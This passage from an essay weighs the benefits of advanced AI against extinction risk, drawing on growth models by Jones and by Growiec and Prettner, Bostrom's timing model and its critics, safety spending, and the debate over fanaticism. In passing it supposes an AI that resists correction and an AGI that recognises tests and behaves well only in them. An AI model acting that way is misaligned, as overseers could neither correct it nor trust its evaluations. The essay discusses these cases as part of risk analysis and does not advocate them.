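When *γ* is 2, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk by about 24 percentage points, while raising growth from 10% to infinity adds only about two. Extra consumption can improve each year of life only up to a limit, but longer lives give people more years. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because each changes how much life people can expect.

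Jones discounts each future year by 1% for impatience, net of births, and by another 1% for the chance of dying. If we ignore growth, the future is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life today, and halving mortality raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. This multiplies the value of the future by 4/3, so a gamble between halving mortality and extinction breaks even when the chance of success is 3/4. People could therefore accept a 25% risk of extinction for the medical progress alone.

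Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones reduces the discount rate so that distant years count for much more, and *γ* is 2, the acceptable risk for a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the singularity also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure partly reflects an assumption that birth rates stay the same, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example without this effect, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles the length of their lives. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

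### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner use the same kind of utility function but reach a far more cautious conclusion. In their main case, *γ* is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% a year, and growth is 30% a year after an AI takeover and 1.75% without one. They ask how late extinction must come for the planner to prefer AI if extinction is certain to happen eventually. They also ask how high a probability of extinction the planner would accept if it can happen only at the moment of takeover.

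| *γ* | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable risk at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years after takeover | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% |

They also consider an AI that starts with the right goals but later departs from them and resists correction. If there is already a 0.003% risk of extinction at takeover, and any such failure would kill everyone 50 years later, the planner in the main case accepts up to a 1.2% chance of that failure. When *γ* is 2, the planner forgoes transformative AI however small the delayed risk is, because the 0.003% risk at takeover is already too high.

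In another scenario, the yearly risk of extinction rises as people grow richer, for example because rapid growth brings pollution or new weapons. The risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds the same amount to it every year. In the main case, the planner builds the AI only if wealth has almost no effect on this risk. But with log utility, the planner would accept a yearly risk that started at about 0.9% and reached about 3.5% after a century.

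A very patient planner can also forgo the AI when *γ* is only 0.7. If the discount rate is 0.2%, ordinary growth already gives the future infinite value, so no finite period of faster growth can make up for extinction that is certain to follow.

Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% is far stricter than anything in Jones's tables, even though their *γ* lies within his range and their growth rate is three times as high. Most of the difference comes from how they measure consumption. They set utility to zero at the minimum needed for survival, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. If today's level is $47,000 a year, people could survive on a dollar a year. When *γ* is 1.5, today's consumption already provides 99.5% of the maximum possible utility, so even infinite consumption could justify a risk of at most about 0.5%.

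The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption in Growiec and Prettner's model, compared with six in Jones's calibration. If the minimum were one-sixteenth of today's consumption, their utility function would match Jones's value of life, and the acceptable risk in their main case would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. They say their results hold for a wide range of parameters, but their tables vary only risk aversion, growth and the discount rate, not the minimum. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that people should refuse small risks.

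They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of extinction at takeover. At that growth rate, the sacrifice only delays each level of consumption by about seven years. This is consistent with the same planner accepting a 45% risk when the only alternative is no AI, because developing AI can be worth the risk while reducing that risk is still very valuable.

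### Which value of *γ* is right?

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of *γ* above 1 because most of the empirical estimates they cite are above 1. Jones finds a *γ* of 1 or less unappealing because infinite consumption would then justify any risk short of certain extinction.

Economists estimate *γ* from choices such as how much people save or work, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same value applies to extinction risk. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a random 10% of people, because each person's own risk is the same. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk than Jones calculates.

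Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to accept the risk, and they think such people have exceptionally little aversion to existential risk. Someone with log utility and someone with a *γ* of 2 could agree on every fact about AI, including a 20% risk of extinction, and still disagree about whether 10% growth would justify that risk.

The ceiling is also open to doubt. It makes sense if AI provides more of what people already consume, but AI might also provide experiences that people can't buy today at any level of consumption. If these raised the ceiling from 7 to 12, infinite consumption would justify a risk of 50% instead of 14%. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a related criticism of growth models, including Jones's: consumption, total utility and survival leave much of what makes a life good unspecified. A world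 with superintelligence could also lack things people value now, such as useful work, in which case the models would overstate the benefit.

### Would the growth arrive?

Growth of 10% or 30% a year would be unprecedented for a rich country, and Jones has since argued that it may take a long time to arrive. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of interdependent tasks, called "weak links" because the slowest one limits output. In such a model, if software accounts for 2% of the economy and is no easier to replace than the other tasks, even an infinite supply of it might make people only about 2% richer, because everything else would still take as long as before.

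In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in American private business since 1950. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. This happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how much weight each side gives to bottlenecks. The economists' slower forecasts fit the historical record, since electricity and computers took about 50 years to transform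 the economy. But neither technology could do the tasks that still required people, and an AI that could do them would remove the bottlenecks on which the slower forecasts depend.

Slower or delayed growth reduces the acceptable risk. In Jones's second model, with *γ* at 2 and no change in mortality, AI that immediately raised growth from 2% to 2.5% would justify a risk of less than 1%. If growth reached 10%, but only 20 years after people took the risk, the limit would fall from 4.9% to about 2.3%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones warns that such a delay is plausible, because weak links in the economy slow the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner. Making the economy much richer requires improving nearly every link, but a criminal with a powerful AI could do great harm by breaking just one, such as the financial system.

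The risk may also be lower in a world of slow growth, so *B* and *p* should come from the same forecast.

Rapid growth might not benefit everyone. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) describes research in which transformative AI makes output grow very fast while workers' share of income collapses. If average consumption rises tenfold but half of the population gains nothing, the break-even risk in the single gamble falls from 13% to about 7% when *γ* is 2, because extra consumption adds little to the utility of people who are already rich. In a talk on the subject of his 2026 essay, Jones notes that an economy this rich would have an enormous amount to redistribute, though he expects the transition might be hard.

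Environmental damage would have a smaller effect. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates that without new climate policy, the warming caused by AI would offset between a fifth and a quarter of AI's economic gains. Because extra consumption has diminishing returns, losing a quarter of the gain from a tenfold rise in consumption would reduce the break-even risk only from 13.0% to 12.7%.

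### Would superintelligence solve the problems people want it to solve?

Supporters of rapid development expect superintelligence not only to increase growth but also to end poverty, disease and climate change. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that this confuses intelligence with the power to get things done. Poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. A machine might find a better plan, but the plan would also have to be affordable, quick and morally acceptable to the people carrying it out, and such a plan may not exist.

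The essay also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Bats, bees and people are each good at different things, so a system that far surpassed humans in some respects could still lack the abilities a particular problem requires. The essay doubts that anyone can build such a system soon, but it bases those doubts on the weaknesses of older AI models, which newer ones far outperform. The argument about coordination doesn't depend on those weaknesses, since governments already know many ways to reduce emissions and have been slow to use them.

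Some benefits don't depend on persuading people to cooperate, however. A cheap source of clean energy would reduce emissions even if nobody who bought it cared about the climate. A cure for cancer would need trials, factories and doctors, but patients would want it. Medical progress also matters most in Jones's calculation, so doubts about it have a large effect on how much risk is justified. With *γ* at 2 and 10% growth, an AI that was sure to halve mortality if it didn't kill everyone would justify a 29% risk of extinction. If it had only an even chance of halving mortality, it would justify about 19%.

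## Does the answer change because people also die without advanced AI?

In Jones's growth model, longer lives justified far more risk than faster growth did. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, extends this idea much further, to an AI that could stop people from ageing. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, and almost everyone alive now will die within a century if nothing changes. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, which a player can safely refuse.

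He takes a person-affecting view, so he counts only people alive today. He leaves the impersonal view for later work and sets aside possibilities that most people would find outlandish, such as digital minds and trade between superintelligences.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

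(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This is the break-even formula with years of life as the unit of value. The loss *L* is 40 years and the benefit *B* is 1,360, so *B*/(*B* + *L*) is 97%. If AI gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, *B* would be only 20 and the threshold would fall to 20/60, or 33%. The very high threshold therefore depends on AI curing ageing, not just some diseases. Bostrom also considers that life might be better as well as longer. If each year after the launch were worth two of today's, the thresholds would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

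Bostrom offers this as a deliberately simple model. When a reader took it to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, he replied that saying so could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that, under its assumptions, advanced AI raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%.

### How long is it worth waiting?

People could also launch superintelligence later, when more safety research has made it safer, but some people would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, a fraction *m*₀ = 1/40 of people die each year before the launch, and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 die each year after a successful one, while research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year.

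Suppose the risk is now *p* and everyone waits a little longer. Research removes the risk at a rate of *rp* a year, where *r* is about 0.105 if the yearly cut is 10%. Meanwhile people die at the rate *m*₀, but waiting robs them of a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Those who wait also get an ordinary year of life, worth *m*₁ of the 1,400 years they hope for. The gains equal the loss when *rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), which gives

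*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to this level, or immediately if it is already lower. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the level is 19%. The best delay is then eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

Faster research doesn't always shorten the best delay before launch. If the risk starts at 80% and research cuts it by only 0.1% a year, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is best. With a yearly cut of 1% or 10%, the best delay is about 14 years, and with a cut of 90% it is less than two years, because the risk soon disappears.

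Bostrom then changes how he values the extra years. Each row of the table adds an assumption to the row above. The two columns of delays assume that research cuts the risk by 10% a year. The last column, which follows from his formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if research makes no progress.

| Assumptions | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Highest acceptable risk without progress |
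|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 97% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 44% |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years | 72% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 61% |

Discounting has the largest effect on the last column. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth only 33 years today and an expected 40 years are worth 18, so launching less than doubles the value of a person's future. If life is also better after the launch, launching sooner becomes more attractive again.

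For the last row, Bostrom uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, a typical value from research on how people value the length of their own lives. This coefficient differs from Jones's *γ*, which concerns consumption. A person with a coefficient of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the discounted value of the rest of their life. Many people would refuse that bet, and Bostrom remarks that few would take it at 50%. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of death for the same gain has a coefficient of about 0.85, which lowers the highest acceptable risk in the last row from 61% to about 18%.

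The death rate in the model also makes short delays look worse than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people die each year. The model's rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, is about three times as high because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. If we put 0.8% into the formula for equally valued years, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, that takes 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay would be slightly shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but still many times longer than Bostrom's.

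### Pausing at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished AGI to study. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. It then cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next 12. Research in those 16 months removes nearly half of the remaining risk, which would have taken almost 13 years at the earlier pace. If the risk is 50% today, the best plan is to wait those 16 months before launching the finished AGI, and to reach AGI sooner if possible so that the pause can begin earlier.

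The advice depends on invented rates. If progress did not speed up at the end, there would be no reason to hurry towards AGI in order to pause there. A finished AGI would certainly be easier to study than one that has not been built, but it might also recognise tests and behave well in them.

Waiting would also do less harm if people had other ways to stay alive. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would, within five years, slow age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with less risk of dying first than they now face over ten years. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, although they are the obvious alternative for someone who wants to live longer. Others asked why he ignored cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress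 in either field would make it best to wait longer, but pointed out that few people sign up for cryonics and that research on ageing has moved slowly so far.

### Who would gain?

The best time to launch differs from person to person. About 5% of 80-year-olds die each year. If the risk fell by 10% a year, an 80-year-old who cared only about living longer would want to launch once it reached 32%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so waiting another year doesn't reduce their life expectancy. They would gain by waiting as long as research kept reducing the risk, unless life after the launch would be much better.

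Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. He adds that, on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, the launch should come earlier than his other calculations imply. He also considers the view that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would justify much longer delays, because it shrinks the benefit and leaves the young with the most to lose. He rejects it, partly because old people do. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

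All these calculations assume that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life, which several commenters doubted. Suppose only one person in ten received the treatment and the rest lived for 40 years as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. But that figure is an average. Nine people in ten would risk death and gain nothing, so their own break-even risk would be zero. A prioritarian would also have much less reason to hurry if the people left out were the poor.

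Some commenters feared a worse outcome, in which whoever controlled the superintelligence would use it to dominate everyone else. Bostrom's formula requires life after the launch to have a positive value, so it cannot represent a long life of servitude. He mentions that the leading country or a successful company might gain more than others, but treats the question as outside the paper's scope.

### Future generations, preferences and consent

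Häggström agrees that an aligned superintelligence could probably extend life radically. But he objects that Bostrom now leaves out future generations, though his earlier work did much to make them a serious topic. Bostrom can answer that he is only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is still responsible for which calculation he publishes first, especially when an AI catastrophe might prevent him from publishing the other.

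Including future generations greatly changes the best delay. The main danger in waiting is then that some other disaster ends humanity before AI can help prevent it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that danger against the risk from AI itself. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a successful AI would remove that danger, and research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. It is then best to wait until the risk from AI is about 0.9%, which takes 29 years if the risk starts at 20%. If the other disasters are ten times less likely, the best wait is 51 years.

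Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole. He also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk. A better safety technique might then increase the total risk, if it persuaded someone to launch an advanced AI immediately when they would otherwise have waited.

Häggström's next objection is about what living people want. Bostrom accounts for people caring about each other. He thinks grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, who have time to wait, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and that the two roughly cancel. Häggström replies that this leaves out concern for people who are not yet alive. He guesses that most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life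 of 1,000 years.

He offers no survey to support the guess. Patients often accept operations with more than a 1% risk of death to gain a few extra years, so refusing his bet would not show that people place little value on a long life. They might refuse because everyone would die together.

Another reader separates these two concerns with a comparison. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity the launch is expected to kill. In his simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than killing 97% of people for certain and giving the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The reader thinks almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

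Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are equal. An egalitarian might also object to the second deal because it leaves people with very unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they make the second deal worse without making the first any better. They also rely on moral considerations that his models leave out.

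Finally, Häggström asks who has the right to take such a risk. He thinks it reasonable to ask for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and Häggström finds the omission shockingly elitist.

In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader similarly complained that the surgeon in the surgery analogy seems to decide without asking the patient. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably has the final say but may still want an analysis of the options. One can work out how a decision would affect people without settling who should make it. He also expects the actual process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the useful question is which way various people might want to nudge it.

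That answer defends his calculation but does not meet Häggström's demand. Someone could reply to Häggström that a dying patient has not consented to a delay either. But a launch that kills everyone is irreversible, while a majority that refuses the risk this year can still accept it later, though some people will have died by then.

### How Bostrom defends the choice of moral view

In the discussion, one critic said that the person-affecting view's conclusion follows almost automatically from its premises. If only the present generation matters, and only AI can save it from death, then that generation should accept an enormous risk. By the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a small chance of immortality.

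Bostrom replied that he would not defend the view as correct, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views, or as one party in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to examine the parts separately. He added that he had earlier written papers from the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, and often leave those later people with debts.

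The critic accepted that politicians care less about future people, but said they still care somewhat. He said almost any politician would regard it as a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all then lived out happy lives. If he is right, the pure person-affecting view leaves out something that most people value, even if they value it less than their own families. That is enough to change the answer when the risk is large. Suppose people alive today value humanity having any future as much as they value 100 more years of their own lives. In the break-even calculation, *L* then rises from 40 to 140, and the threshold falls from 97% to about 91%. If AI adds only 20 years, the threshold falls from 33% to 12.5%.

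### Why the total payoff settles few decisions

People rarely have to choose between launching advanced AI now and never launching it. Governments and companies usually decide how fast to go, what tests to require and how much to spend on safety. These choices can be extremely important even if the net expected payoff of AI as a whole is zero.

The formula shows why. The payoff (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* is the same as

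*B* − *p*(*B* + *L*),

so reducing *p* by one percentage point always adds a hundredth of *B* + *L*. If the loss is nine times the benefit, that is 0.1*B*. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks that AI is worth nothing on balance, and someone who puts it at 1% thinks that it is worth 0.9*B*, but both should value the removal of one percentage point equally. For the first person, a delay that removed the point would be worthwhile even if it also lost a tenth of the benefit.

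The right baseline also depends on who is choosing. Suppose a company believes it could launch a superintelligence first with a 10% risk, and that if it stopped, its rivals would launch one with a 12% risk. The company's launch has an expected payoff of zero compared with a world without AI, but 0.2*B* compared with its rivals' launch. A company can therefore regard AI as a poor gamble for humanity and still have a reason to build it. This reasoning is dangerous because several companies can each believe they are the careful one, and each new competitor may push the others to hurry.

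Waiting is also valuable when people expect to learn something. According to Jones's summary, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large costs and benefits if the costs are irreversible. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the loss is again nine times the benefit, and the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average risk is 10%, so launching immediately has an expected payoff of zero. Now suppose a year of tests would reveal the true risk but lose 1% of the benefit. People could then launch if the risk was 1%, for a payoff of 0.89*B*, and refuse if it was 19%. The expected payoff of waiting is half of 0.89*B*, or about 0.45*B*. People could launch at once and learn from experience if the harm were reversible, but not if it killed everyone.

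Bostrom also adds tests to his model, but they are much weaker. A system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so a single pass is only slight evidence of safety. The tests still help in all eight of his scenarios. In one, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. He stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

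How a delay comes about also matters. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use some or all of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but present leads are only a few months. A government could impose a longer moratorium, though it might exempt the military and so move the work into secret programmes. An international ban could avoid that problem if inspectors could verify it, but it might become permanent, and enforcing it might require dangerous powers of surveillance and control. Computers and algorithms could keep improving during any pause, making progress more sudden once it ended.

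For these reasons, Bostrom denies that his models support any particular policy. In the discussion, he accepted that people may well quote them as if they did. He mainly lists ways a pause could backfire, and briefly mentions possible side benefits such as more money for safety research. A fair comparison would also need an equally detailed list of ways hurrying could backfire.

### How much is safety work worth?

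Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous, so his answer doesn't depend on whether AI is worth building. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

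In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should increase safety spending until another dollar of it adds no more to expected utility than another dollar of consumption would. Jones rearranges this condition as

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, and *δ* is the probability of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, *v*, is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives a *v* of about 180. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable figure for *δ* over two decades and 0.01 as a low one for *η*. Multiplying the three gives

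0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety, or roughly $1,500 a year for each American.

The full model, in a January 2025 draft, gives a much larger answer. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. By the model's equation, this would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%.

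The two answers differ mainly because of *η*. In the baseline solution, a 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by about 0.27%, which is 27 times the reduction the rough calculation assumes. Nobody has measured how effective safety spending would be. The table shows how the best level of spending changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
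|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count for twice as much as those alive now | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives weight to future generations, so even someone who takes Bostrom's person-affecting view has reason to spend a great deal on safety. A higher risk would justify spending more. At a 5% risk, the median estimate in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, Jones's equation gives spending of about a third of GDP.

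Under some assumptions, however, the right amount to spend is zero. If spending were one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, or the risk were 0.1%, the first dollar would do less good than a dollar of consumption. Jones ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of values for the other unknowns. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in only 13% of the simulations.

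These results are stronger evidence for spending much more on safety research than for any exact figure. The model puts no limit on how quickly a country could train researchers or find useful projects for them, and 15.8% of GDP would be more than $13,000 a year for each American. A government could start with much less and learn how effective the spending is. Jones doubts that AI companies will spend enough on their own, because most of the harm they risk would fall on other people. He suggests considering a tax on AI processors to fund safety research.

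## Should a chance of losing everything decide the matter?

The break-even formula assumes that people should maximise expected value. Some critics say this rule lets a tiny chance of disaster outweigh an almost certain benefit. Others say it leads people to accept gambles that will probably end in ruin. If either objection is right, the sign of the net expected payoff is not enough to decide whether people should build advanced AI.

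### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic the next day to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. His expected gain is therefore 100 days, less the one he gives up, and because he maximises expected value he hands over the wallet.

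Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution. Being more sceptical would not help Pascal, because the mugger could promise more.

Philosophers call this way of choosing fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the view that for any certain finite good and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that having that chance of winning it is better. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) adds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

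The claim about harm matters more for AI. Suppose a medical AI is almost certain to save a million lives but has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of killing everyone. If extinction would also prevent the 10²³ lives that Bostrom thought the Virgo Supercluster could hold at once, the expected loss is 10²³/10¹⁵, or 100 million lives. Maximizing expected value would then mean not using the AI, even though it would almost certainly save a million people and harm nobody.

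### Why every way out has a cost

Most people want to refuse the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to do so consistently. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving him 10 years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and the chance of getting it by 0.999, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

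Beckstead and Thomas call someone timid who refuses one of the swaps, however large the prize, and reckless who approves of them all. Being reckless is nearly the same as being fanatical. The only other possibility is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C, an option they mostly leave aside.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Petra Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, which is just high enough for Pascal to refuse the mugger in the thought experiment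 "Pascal's mugging", but he lets people set their own threshold within reason.

But an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over a century is about one in nine million per hour. Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore the risk in each hour, and so ignore the whole 10%. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) adds that some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, none of which one should ignore. One example would be a draw in which each of a billion tickets wins a different valuable prize.

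Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version of the rule, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, except to break ties. This version no longer ignores extinction when it is divided into hours. But it gives strange results near the threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold counts for no more than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. Kosonen notes that people who follow this rule can also pay for something they could have kept for free.

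Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes between ignoring a low objective chance, such as the odds in a fair lottery, and ignoring a low degree of belief that reflects uncertainty about the world. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is a degree of belief, and he could easily be wrong about it by a factor of a million. That uncertainty seems a better reason to ignore the number than its smallness alone, but it doesn't make the true risk zero.

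**Putting a ceiling on value.** If no number of extra days could be worth more to Pascal than a million ordinary ones, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. Jones's model also has a ceiling when *γ* is 2, but only on the utility of a year's consumption. The number of years and people can still grow without limit, so the mugger could still promise enough to make his offer worth accepting.

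If total value has a ceiling, the importance of what people do here depends on what happens in places they can never affect. Suppose the value of *N* good lives is *N*/(*N* + 10¹²), which never exceeds 1. If humanity's future contains 10¹² good lives and nobody else exists, extinction reduces total value by 0.5. If distant galaxies already contain 10¹⁵ good lives, extinction reduces it by only about 0.000001. Beckstead and Thomas find this dependence implausible, since helping the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would hardly be trivial just because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

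A ceiling also makes people extremely cautious about very good outcomes. Suppose ten billion happy years would bring a person close to the ceiling, and a coin toss will give them those years on heads or an hour of misery on tails. If the ceiling is low enough, they should refuse to increase the ten billion years to 10⁸⁰ when doing so would add one second to the misery. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad outcomes can be even harder to believe, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less.

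**Accepting fanaticism.** Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. He distrusts the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In experiments he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in 100 as on evidence wrong one time in a million. People would also pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

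Monton argues that we live only once, so we can't expect to make enough bets for a long shot to succeed. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on many different people's decisions, so even long shots will eventually succeed if enough people take them. This is a good reply when the bets are separate donations to charity, but it fails for a gamble that could kill everyone, because a loss would leave no one to make further bets.

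Fanaticism has problems of its own. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. But every possible prize is finite, so the gamble is ranked as better than every one of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reckless view must either allow something like this or deny a principle that is even harder to give up: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.

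Reckless people also struggle to avoid an obsession with infinity. If a large enough finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize makes any chance worth taking, however small. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible. They still spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia, and never become certain enough of its impossibility to stop.

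Even someone who thinks fanaticism is probably false may find it hard to avoid. Suppose you are 99% confident in a moral theory with a ceiling on value and 1% confident in one without. If you average their utilities, the average has no ceiling, because 1% of a number that can grow forever can also grow forever. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this can be an objection to averaging moral theories in this way.

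### Is the risk from AI tiny?

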